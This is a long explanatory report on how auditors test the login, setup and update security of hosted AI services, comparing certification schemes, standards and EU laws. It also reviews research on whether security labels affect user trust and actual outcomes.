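If a provider's policy is to lock an account after ten failed logins, the auditor takes a test account, enters a wrong password ten times and then enters the correct one. The service passes only if it refuses the correct password. The last step is necessary because many login pages show the same error message for a wrong password and a locked account. If the auditor tried only wrong passwords, a service with no limit could appear to pass.

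The auditor repeats this test on every route into the account, including the mobile app, the API, the page for one-time codes and the recovery page. The service fails if any route lacks a limit, because an attacker would choose that route. A service without passwords, such as Claude, needs the same test for its emailed codes.

This procedure does not cover password spraying. To test for that, the auditor can enter one wrong password on each of 50 test accounts and see whether the service slows further login attempts or alerts its staff. Real attackers spread their guesses over many internet addresses, so passing this test is weaker evidence of protection than seeing an account lock.

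#### No secrets in source code

The auditor runs a scanner that looks for text resembling keys and passwords. The scan should cover the current code, its older versions, container images and system prompts. Before the scan, a staff member plants a few fake keys. If the scanner misses them, the auditor cannot rely on a clean result.

The service fails if the current code contains a working secret. A key in an old version is harmless once the provider has cancelled it, so the auditor can note it without failing the service. If the old key still works, the service should fail too, although a provider might object because criterion 8 does not mention old versions.

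Scanners often miss passwords that look like ordinary words. They also can't search code that the provider forgot to hand over, so the auditor should compare the list of scanned projects with the list of projects that the build server uses.

#### Rejection of an altered update

The auditor needs a test server with the same updater and settings as the real one, and offers it a series of updates.

| Update | Correct result |
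|---|---|
| Genuine new version | Server installs it |
| One byte of the code changed | Server refuses |
| One byte of the model weights changed | Server refuses |
| System prompt changed after signing | Server refuses |
| Signature deleted | Server refuses |
| Valid signature from a different signer | Server refuses |
| Genuine but older version | Server refuses unless staff have approved a rollback |

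The test includes a genuine update because an updater that rejected every file would otherwise pass. The service fails if the server installs any altered file, even if it displays a warning. Criterion 6 does not clearly cover the system prompt or an older version, so an auditor might report problems with either as weaknesses without failing the service.

If staff can copy files onto the real server without using the updater, the test reveals little about what runs there, so the auditor should also check who has permission to do this. An operator that rents its model has no weights to alter and can only show audit reports from its supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check whether those reports covered AI-specific risks.

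### How many accounts to check

One test account is usually enough to test an attempt limit on a given login route, because the same software handles every account. Other settings differ from one account to the next. Suppose the insurance company requires a second login factor on all 2,000 staff accounts, but some accounts don't have one. If a share *d* of the accounts breaks the rule, a random sample of *n* accounts misses all of them with probability

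(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d* = 5% and the auditor checks *n* = 25 accounts, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.95^25, or about 28%, even though 100 accounts have no second factor. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor needs to check at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4 accounts, which rounds up to 59.

| Share of accounts that break the rule | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed for 95% detection |
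|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

The formula assumes a very large number of accounts. With 2,000 accounts, the true chance of detection is only slightly higher for samples of this size. It matters much more that the auditor picks the accounts at random from a complete list, because the calculation does not apply if the provider picks them.

Random samples often miss rare faults, and an attacker may need only one. If a single administrator account lacks a second factor, a sample of 59 has only a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every administrator account and sample only the rest.

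Checking all the accounts automatically is better still. The login system can usually export a list of accounts and their settings, and a short program can pick out every account without a second factor in seconds. This would find all 100 such accounts in the example, whereas a sample of 59 would include about three of them. The auditor still has to confirm that the list is complete, since the model server may have accounts that the company's login system does not manage. "Second factor enabled" could also mean either that users must enter a code or only that they can, which the auditor can check by logging in to a few test accounts.

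Samples are still useful where a person has to read each item, such as the written approvals for new accounts. If one item in a sample of 59 is faulty, as many as about 9% of all the items could be faulty. The provider should then check all the other items for the same fault instead of correcting only the one the auditor found.

### One date or a longer period

All the tests above show how a service behaves on the day of the test. A provider may have tightened its settings the week before, or may relax them the week after. Suppose staff switch off signature checks during an outage and forget to switch them back on for 14 days. An auditor who inspects the server on one random day that year has about a 4% chance (14 in 365) of seeing the fault.

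The auditor needs records to judge a whole period. For criterion 7, on timely updates, the auditor could list every security fix released in the past year for the software the service uses, then compare each release date with the date the provider installed the fix. The auditor could measure these delays against the provider's own deadline, if it has one. The auditor could also find the 14 days without signature checks in the records of setting changes, provided that the system logged the change and nobody could delete the entry.

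An auditor can check some requirements on a single day, such as whether the source code contains secrets, but needs an update history to judge whether updates are timely. A new service has no such history, so its first audit can show that the provider has designed a sensible update process, but not that staff follow it.

Follow-up audits can supply the missing history. SME Portal's *Audit and certification bodies*, a Swiss government guide, explains that certifiers usually carry out supervisory audits once a year and a renewal audit before the certificate expires. The yearly audits are narrower than the initial one. In its yearly audits, KPMG, which certifies companies, reviews pre-selected areas and changes to the management system and the technical environment.

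Providers were supposed to undergo two quality checks during the label's three-year term, according to Daily Excelsior's *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace*. ThePrint placed the checks after the second and third years, but the label would already have expired by the second check. SGS's page gives the three-year term but doesn't mention the checks, so it is unclear whether they still take place.

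### What an update does to a certificate

If a provider introduces a new model every three months, it will use 12 models during the label's three-year term. An initial audit and two follow-up checks would examine at most three of them.

Whether a certificate still applies after an update depends on what the auditor certified. SQS's *Zertifikat* (2025), an ISO 27001 certificate for the Swiss Paraplegic Centre, covers the processes the centre's IT department uses to provide services to the wider group. It is valid from December 2025 to December 2028 and does not name any software version. The department can replace every program it runs and stay within the certificate's scope, as long as it still follows the certified processes.

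This is reasonable for a certificate about processes, because providers would be less willing to install fixes if each update ended their security certificate. But it can mislead a customer who wants to know about a particular model. Suppose an auditor watches the claims assistant ignore hidden instructions in 490 of 500 letters. That result applies to the model tested, with its system prompt and tools, so it no longer describes the service after the supplier replaces the model, even though the certificate may still be valid.

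One solution is to repeat the audit after important changes. The Cloud Security Alliance wants independent assessments at least once a year, and expects significant changes to trigger new or updated ones. Swiss e-voting has had repeated audits of this kind. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) describes a first full audit, followed by further audits that included checks on the initial findings. Repeated audits are easier to justify for a national voting system than for a chatbot whose developer changes it every month.

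Dividing the job would probably work better for most AI services. The auditor certifies the provider's process for testing and releasing updates, and the provider runs the agreed tests on each new model and keeps the results. At the next follow-up audit, the auditor picks several updates and checks whether the provider ran the tests before release. Changes to the controls themselves, such as a new login method, a different signing system or a tool with access to more data, should prompt an earlier visit. The audit report should also record the model version, and a hash of the weights if the provider has them, so customers can tell which model the auditor examined.

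### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

Auditors can follow the same procedure and still disagree about the result, because several of the label's criteria use terms such as "best practice" and "state of the art". The advantage of these terms over exact rules is that they don't go out of date. If the label had required regular password changes, for example, providers would now have to do something NIST tells services not to do.

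The disadvantage is that a provider's result may depend on who carries out the audit. Claude's emailed login links, or a login with a password and a text-message code, could pass with one auditor and fail with another, and the provider cannot know in advance which will happen.

The foundation was aware of the problem. According to Swiss Digital Initiative's *Work in progress*, its expert committee considered rewording the criteria to make them more precise for the auditing firm. In 2021 the foundation also promised a glossary and expected to start work on it that June. Its arrangements with auditors may have helped. Kaliff asked for one firm with exclusive auditing rights, and for the same auditors to remain available for two years. A provider therefore couldn't choose a more lenient firm, and a small group of auditors could develop a shared view of what the criteria meant, though outsiders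 could not see what that view was.

The owner of a label could measure how much its auditors disagree by having two of them assess the same service separately and comparing their results for each criterion. If auditors often disagree on a criterion, the owner could add examples to its guidance without rewriting the criterion. Auditors can also make their judgements easier to check by naming the benchmark they used. An auditor who writes "The login meets the password rules in the fourth revision of NIST SP 800-63B, but the service still accepts text-message codes" instead of "The login follows best practice" shows readers what was compared and when the comparison may need updating.

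## Certification schemes, standards and laws compared

A provider that wants to show that its AI service is secure has several alternatives to the Swiss Digital Trust Label. It can follow ETSI's standard for AI systems, hire an auditor to apply a German or American catalogue, or certify its management against an ISO standard. Some of these schemes cover a particular service, while others cover only how a company is run. EU law also imposes mandatory requirements, but they don't apply to many hosted AI services.

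### ETSI's standard for AI systems

EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025, covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and includes the rules on updates cited in earlier sections. It sets out 13 principles across five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff in AI security<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Assess threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
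| Development | 5. Track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Inform users and other affected people |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models securely |

Each principle has several provisions, most of which name who has to act. In the insurance example, the supplier of the assistant is the developer and the insurer is the system operator. The insurer is probably also a "data custodian", the standard's term for whoever controls permissions to the data. If the insurer adapts the model, for example by training it further on old claims, the insurer becomes a developer too.

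Under EN 304 223, developers must security-test what they release, publish hashes of the model components they share, and provide security updates where possible. Operators must test the system before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and give users guidance on configuration. Both must address access control. An operator that relies on an outside provider must investigate that provider, but the standard only recommends making sure that the provider also follows it, so an operator could comply even if its provider does not.

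The text grew out of British government guidance. Hall, writing from inside the UK's technology department, traces its history in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. It began with guidelines that the British and American cybersecurity agencies wrote together in 2023. The department then developed a voluntary code of practice, which became an ETSI technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard that December. The final version's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code" without explaining which code it means.

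ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for the whole AI life cycle, though formally it is a European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Slovenia, for example, published it as a national standard in January 2026. National adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow the standard.

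### What the standard requires on login, set-up and updates

The main rule on access, provision 5.2.2-1, requires developers and operators to review how they control access and "identify appropriate measures" to protect their APIs, models and data, and the systems they use for training and processing. The literal wording only requires an organisation to identify measures, though any sensible auditor would also expect it to use them. The provisions don't mention passwords, second factors, attempt limits or account recovery. Hall describes the standard as turning principles into "clear, testable requirements", which is true of the rule on hashes but not of this one.

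Other provisions are more specific about programs. A developer that offers an API to outside customers must apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on how often a customer can call the model. When an AI system connects to other systems, it may have only the permissions it needs, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. That would rule out the all-access database account from the insurance example. Criteria 4 to 10 of the Swiss label contain no equally direct rule.

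On set-up, the standard requires a risk review whenever someone introduces or changes a configuration option. An administrator who switches a model server from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0 would have to consider the risks first. Developers must also use technical controls to separate their development environments from other systems. But the standard has no rule on open ports or secure default settings, so the software can still arrive with an unsafe default. It also describes some developer duties as "less applicable" to open-source models, without identifying them.

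Updates get the most attention of the three controls. The standard covers hashes, version control, retesting and notice to users, but it sets no deadline for fixes and does not require signatures.

### Can anyone assess it yet?

EN 304 223 refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard's provisions. The reference gives the title, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, but no date or version number. TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. In May, ETSI's article on the standard mentioned an implementation guide and comparisons with other countries' rules, but no assessment document.

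It is therefore unclear what TS 104 216 will require. If it resembles the companion to ETSI's device standard, it will contain a test for each provision and will have to define what counts as an "appropriate measure" for a login page. Until it is published, a provider can declare that it follows EN 304 223 and an auditor can check this claim, but two auditors may use very different tests.

ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a separate document that is easy to confuse with this one. It sets out a framework for repeated, audit-based assessment of AI systems that change over time, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026). It is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Continuous assessment could solve the problem of certificates that remain valid after the model an auditor tested has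 been changed or replaced, but the framework does not specify what to check on a login page.

### Germany's C5 and AIC4

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, publishes two catalogues that auditors use together. C5 covers cloud services in general. According to the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, AIC4 adds criteria for services that use machine learning. These criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

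AIC4 builds on C5 without repeating its requirements. For example, C5 requires a cloud provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 requires it to include AI-specific attacks among those risks. A customer who wants a full picture needs both reports, because an AIC4 report alone contains little about how users log in.

Under both catalogues, the provider hires an independent auditor, who writes a detailed report called an attestation rather than issuing a certificate in the usual sense. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, an online guide to security rules, a Type 1 report covers the controls on a specific date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a sustained period. A Type 2 report could reveal, for example, that staff switched off signature checks for two weeks. The BSI does not choose the auditors or review AIC4 reports, and it warns customers to analyse the reports themselves.

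Third-party copies of C5's 2020 edition show how much more specific it is than EN 304 223:

- Criterion PSS-05 requires the provider to offer strong multi-factor login at every access point to the service and to make it mandatory for privileged users, according to The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) PSS-05*.
- The provider's own staff need a second factor to reach the production environment, the systems that serve real customers (The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) IDM-09*).
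- If the service uses passwords, an initial password expires after 14 days at most, and the service must inform users when their password changes or someone resets it. myctrl.tools' *Confidentiality of Authentication Information* reproduces this criterion, PSS-07.

PSS-07 also requires the provider to enforce its own rules on password length and complexity. NIST tells services not to require mixtures of character types, so a provider that wants to satisfy both has to define "complexity" carefully.

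The BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026. KPMG counts 168 criteria, up from 121. The new edition has 14 controls on managing cryptographic keys, up from two, and new controls on patches and software containers. These changes matter for AI services because many model servers run in containers and much depends on signing keys. The new edition becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, but providers may use it earlier. Until then, a customer comparing two C5 reports should check which edition each one used.

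"Binding" here means auditors must use the new edition. The catalogue itself is non-binding, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) notes, but other laws can require a C5 report. According to Rödl & Partner (2025), an audit and law firm, German law has required a Type 2 report in the healthcare sector since July 2025. Cost is a problem for smaller providers. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* (2026), the process is extensive and expensive, so mainly established companies can manage it.

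AIC4 has not had a similar revision, because the BSI decided not to update it while international work on AI test methods was still moving quickly. The BSI also did not design the criteria for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour. Developers now widely use this method to train chatbots and agents, so AIC4 fits an image classifier better than the claims assistant.

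### Two American schemes

HITRUST, a US company that certifies information security, offers a certification for the security of AI systems. It covers 13 threats, including prompt injection, and adds up to 44 AI requirements to one of the company's ordinary security assessments. Outside assessors do most of the testing, and HITRUST decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts one year with either of the two lighter assessments, e1 and i1, and two years with the most thorough, r2.

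Only providers of AI systems can get this AI certification. An insurer that uses another company's chatbot does not qualify, but one that builds its own application around a rented model might. The AI requirements are added to an underlying assessment, and the checks on ordinary logins come mainly from that assessment. Two services with the same AI certification may therefore have had their login pages examined quite differently.

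The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, separates companies that provide models, companies that build applications, and companies in between that run models for others. The Alliance has a separate guide for the last group, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026). Each company arranges yearly audits of the parts it is responsible for.

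This division suits AI services better than a single label for the whole service, since a company that rents a model cannot prove how the model's developer protects the weights. But a customer may need several reports to learn about one assistant, and a good report from the company that runs the model does not cover the application's login page.

The Alliance also runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI alongside the matrix. At the first level, a provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers in a public register. A higher level involves an outside audit. Customers therefore have to check whether a register entry is based on an independent audit or only on the provider's own answers.

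The catalogues overlap considerably. The Art of Service, which sells compliance tools, estimates that a provider following the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix already has evidence for 95 of the 121 criteria in C5's 2020 edition. A large overlap is plausible because C5 drew on the matrix, though the company has an interest in making such comparisons look useful. Much of the difference between schemes is in who checks the provider and what the customer gets to read.

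### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI.

If the supplier of the claims assistant wanted this certificate, an auditor would check whether it has a policy on AI, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems, chooses controls to address them, and corrects problems that its internal audits find. The standard includes a list of possible controls, and the supplier has to explain which ones it uses and why it leaves others out. If the supplier passes the audit, the certificate covers the organisation's management of AI within a stated scope. It normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

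The auditor certifies the company's management system, not the assistant. A company with an excellent procedure for assessing risks can still ship a login page with a serious flaw and keep its certificate, provided that it handles the flaw properly once someone finds it. The older ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant to the three controls here, because its list of controls includes secure authentication, configuration management and the handling of technical vulnerabilities. But it is also a management standard, so certification to it does not cover products either.

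Management certificates are still useful, because a supplier with no procedure for updates will probably install them late. However, "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" does not mean that the chatbot itself has passed a test.

### The schemes side by side

The first table compares how the schemes work.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Who checks | Period covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
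| Digital Trust Label | One digital service | SGS | Three years | On offer; no recent awards found |
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | No set body | None set | In force as a standard; assessment document apparently unpublished |
| C5 | A cloud service | Independent auditor | A date (Type 1) or a period (Type 2) | 2026 edition available, binding from June 2027 |
| AIC4 | The AI part of a cloud service | Independent auditor | As for C5 | Usable, but the BSI has stopped updating it |
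| HITRUST AI certification | A deployed AI system | Outside assessor and HITRUST | One or two years | Offered since 2024 |
| AI Controls Matrix | A provider's part of an AI service | The provider itself or an outside auditor | At least yearly | Version 1.1 since June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks | In use |

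The second compares what they require for the three controls.

| Scheme | Login | Set-up | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label | Best-practice authentication; guessing not feasible | Guidance for users; no secrets in code | Secure, verifiable and timely |
| EN 304 223 | "Appropriate" access control | Risk review of new settings; separate development systems | Hashes, security updates where possible, notice to users |
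| C5 | Multi-factor login available everywhere, mandatory for privileged users | Container management, expanded in 2026 | Patch management, expanded in 2026 |
| AIC4 | Relies on C5; adds access rules for training data | Relies on C5 | Relies on C5; covers testing and validation of models |
| HITRUST AI certification | Mainly from the underlying assessment | Underlying assessment plus AI requirements | Underlying assessment plus AI requirements |
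| AI Controls Matrix | API authentication and request limits | Checks on how applications receive secrets | Signed container images and rollback tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation chooses controls | Organisation chooses controls | Organisation chooses controls |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

All of these schemes are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU AI Act is compulsory, but its main cybersecurity rule, Article 15, applies only to "high-risk" systems. The Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or setting prices for life and health insurance. An insurer's assistant that summarises claims files and drafts letters is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the insurer used it to calculate health insurance premiums.

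Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against planted training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention passwords, default settings or update signatures, though a system without them could hardly resist tampering. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without a mandatory outside check.

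The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. No provider can therefore breach Article 15 in December 2026.

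Parts of the Act already apply, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mostly concerns theft of the model's weights and other attacks on the model, and would not normally cover the theft of a customer's chatbot account.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and hosted services

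The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with authentication, set-up and updates. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Products must have a secure default configuration, protect against unauthorised access through suitable means such as authentication, and be able to receive security updates. Manufacturers must distribute those updates securely and must normally provide them for at least five years.

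Two of the Act's rules address problems with how Ollama handled the fix for its memory leak. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, and must publish information about a vulnerability once a fix is available. Ollama released its fix together with support for a new model family and left it out of the release notes. Whether the Act would cover a particular free program depends partly on whether its maker supplies it commercially. Open-source projects have lighter duties in some cases.

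It is harder to tell whether the Act covers hosted services, because it regulates products. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act also covers remote data processing that supports a product's function, such as a cloud service for managing a smart lock. By the same logic, if a company sells a desktop assistant that cannot answer without the company's own servers, the Act probably covers the relevant server functions as well as the program. It generally does not cover a chatbot that people use only in a browser. It also does not cover the insurer's internal assistant if the insurer never puts it on the market.

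Two companies could therefore run the same model behind the same login page, and only the one that also sells an app would have to meet these requirements. A different EU law, NIS2, covers many cloud providers. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors to manage their security risks, with measures that include multi-factor login "where appropriate". NIS2 regulates the organisation and does not involve approving each service.

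If a high-risk AI product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must still show in its declaration that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires.

### Harmonised standards

Laws such as these state general aims and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods also meet the requirements.

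The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, and the European Commission reports that over 30 are being developed. The first one sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and more detailed standards for particular products are still to come. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists 17 final drafts from ETSI, with final versions due by December. Several require secure default settings, a machine-readable list of the software's components, and the ability to update products after sale. These standards are a way to demonstrate compliance and not a legal duty in themselves, although Poireault writes that manufacturers will have to meet them.

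The 17 product categories include operating systems, browsers, password managers and smart home appliances, but none covers browser-based chatbots in general. The container category could still affect AI services. If its final standard requires secure defaults, Docker may have to stop publishing ports on every address by default.

The standards for the AI Act are less advanced. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, is writing them, and the CEN-CENELEC annual report for 2025 describes that work as still under way. EN 304 223 came from a different process, but ETSI has compared it with the AI Act's requirements and says it can support compliance, especially for high-risk systems. Following it is therefore useful preparation, but does not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity.

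### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

In the United States, some large AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

It is not yet clear what these auditors will examine, or whether they will test customers' logins, check update signatures or publish their findings. For now, a customer cannot treat the accord as a security certificate for ChatGPT or Claude.

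### Which schemes would catch a weak recovery page?

A hypothetical hosted assistant is used only in a browser. People log in with a password and a code from an app, and the login page locks after ten failed attempts. Anyone who clicks "I can't log in" can have a six-digit code sent to the account's email address. Whoever enters the code can choose a new password and switch off the second factor. The recovery page has no attempt limit, and the service sends no notice after a reset.

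An attacker can guess the code without access to the mailbox. If each code lasts ten minutes and the attacker can make 100 guesses a second, they can try 60,000 of the million possible codes, which gives a 6% chance of success. After 12 codes, which takes about two hours, the chance is 1 − 0.94^12, or about 52%. The owner would receive 12 unexplained codes but no message that the password had changed.

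| Scheme or law | Would it detect the flaw? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| C5, Type 2 | Probably | The service must inform users of password resets, and strong login must be available at every access point |
| Digital Trust Label | Probably | Guessing must not be feasible, if the auditor tests the recovery page |
| HITRUST AI certification | Possibly | Depends on the underlying assessment |
| AI Controls Matrix | Possibly | An outside auditor might find it; a self-assessment probably would not |
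| EN 304 223 | Possibly | Requires security testing but does not mention recovery |
| AIC4 without C5 | Unlikely | Covers AI-specific risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Unlikely | Examines management, not the login page |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | The assistant is not high-risk, and the rule does not yet apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | The service is used only in a browser, and most duties start in December 2027 |

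These judgements are based on the wording of each scheme, not on real audits. C5 does best because the service breaks its specific rule on notices. An auditor can reset the password of a test account and record a failure if no message arrives. This rule would not reveal the missing attempt limit, but an auditor who has found one fault in the recovery process is likely to check the rest. The Swiss label has a more direct rule on guessing, but the auditor would find the missing limit only by testing the recovery page as well as the main login.

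The AI-specific schemes do worse because account recovery has nothing to do with AI. They mostly rely on another scheme to cover ordinary security, which is reasonable if the customer knows to ask for both. The order could be reversed for a different flaw. If the assistant followed hidden instructions in a customer's letter, C5 alone might miss the flaw, whereas HITRUST includes prompt injection among its threats and EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand attacks designed for AI.

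Any of these schemes could miss a weakness that falls outside the scope of the audit. Many services buy their login system from another company, and an auditor may accept that company's report without testing the recovery page. KPMG notes that reports under C5:2026 must explain how subcontractors are involved and how the provider dealt with any deviations from the criteria. The auditor could therefore find the missing reset notice, describe it deep in the report and still issue the report, and a customer who only asks whether the provider "has C5" would not learn about the problem.

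## Whether certificates help users and predict better security

Most people who see a security certificate's mark on a website never read the audit report behind it. Researchers have run several experiments on whether the mark affects people's decisions to use a service. There is little evidence on whether certified services suffer fewer or smaller security incidents than other services, and there seems to be none for AI services.

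### A survey using the Swiss label

An early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, used the Digital Trust Label itself. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 laypeople and then surveyed 302 others who matched the Swiss population by age and gender.

Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label and rated the two systems again, imagining that both had received it.

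| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes, willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes, trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes, willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. The label helped more when the stakes were high, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

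The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. No participant used a real AI system. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label at the time, contributed CHF 2,500 towards the survey sample, though the researchers say they worked independently of it.

In the interviews, 11 of 12 people indicated that the label's security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only 2 thought the same of "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". When the survey asked who should award such a label, 49% of answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. SGS, a company, now owns the label, so the label might do less well in a repeat of the survey.

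### Mixed results in later experiments

Later studies have mixed results on whether labels increase trust. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each person got one of four advisers: a human, an automated adviser with no quality mark, an automated adviser certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), or an automated adviser with a mathematical proof of its correctness.

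| Automated adviser | Trust, 1 to 5 | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No quality mark | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. They may be small partly because the description of the certified adviser warned that certification did not ensure it worked correctly, a warning few real labels carry. News that the investment had made or lost money affected trust far more than the certificate did.

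By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels increased trust and the intention to use AI. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less. The first experiment avoided the main weakness of the Swiss survey by comparing separate groups with and without a label, but its 128 participants were recruited through social media and direct messages.

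A certificate may also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most.

Labels can also change what people say about a system more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on warning labels, the reverse of certificates. Warnings about a flattering AI slightly reduced trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

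### When more trust is a benefit

More trust in labelled services helps users only if those services are more secure. Suppose 100 AI services apply for a label and 60 of them are secure. A careful auditor passes 57 of the secure services and 8 of the other 40. About 88% of the labelled services (57 of 65) are then secure, compared with 60% of all applicants, so a customer who picks a labelled service is more likely to get a secure one than a customer who picks an applicant at random.

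A lax auditor passes 57 of the secure services and 38 of the others. Of the labelled services, 60% are secure, the same share as among all applicants, so customers learn nothing about a service's security from its label. Both auditors award the same mark, so people shown it in an experiment would have the same increase in trust whichever auditor awarded it. With the lax auditor, that added trust could do harm, for example by leading someone to upload a medical file they would otherwise have kept private.

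People may also misunderstand what a good auditor checked. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered the shops' business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Labels may also put secure services at a disadvantage if their owners never applied for one.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most direct figures on security outcomes come from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It certifies organisations, not individual AI services. Its five areas are firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates, which overlap with the three controls of authentication, set-up and updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus,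 adds independent tests.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. The government used the 92% figure in a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary to argue that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

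The figures are encouraging but do not prove that certificates predict better security. Pye Tait Consulting reports 80% fewer claims but not the number of claims, so the difference could be 2 against 10 or 200 against 1,000. Claims may also undercount incidents, because an organisation may not claim for a small loss or may never notice a break-in.

The larger problem is self-selection, because organisations that choose certification may already be more careful than the rest. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and each year careful organisations make one claim per 1,000 organisations while others make ten.

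| | 10,000 certified | 10,000 uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful organisations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Their claims | 9 | 1 |
| Other organisations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Their claims | 10 | 90 |
| Total claims | 19 | 91 |

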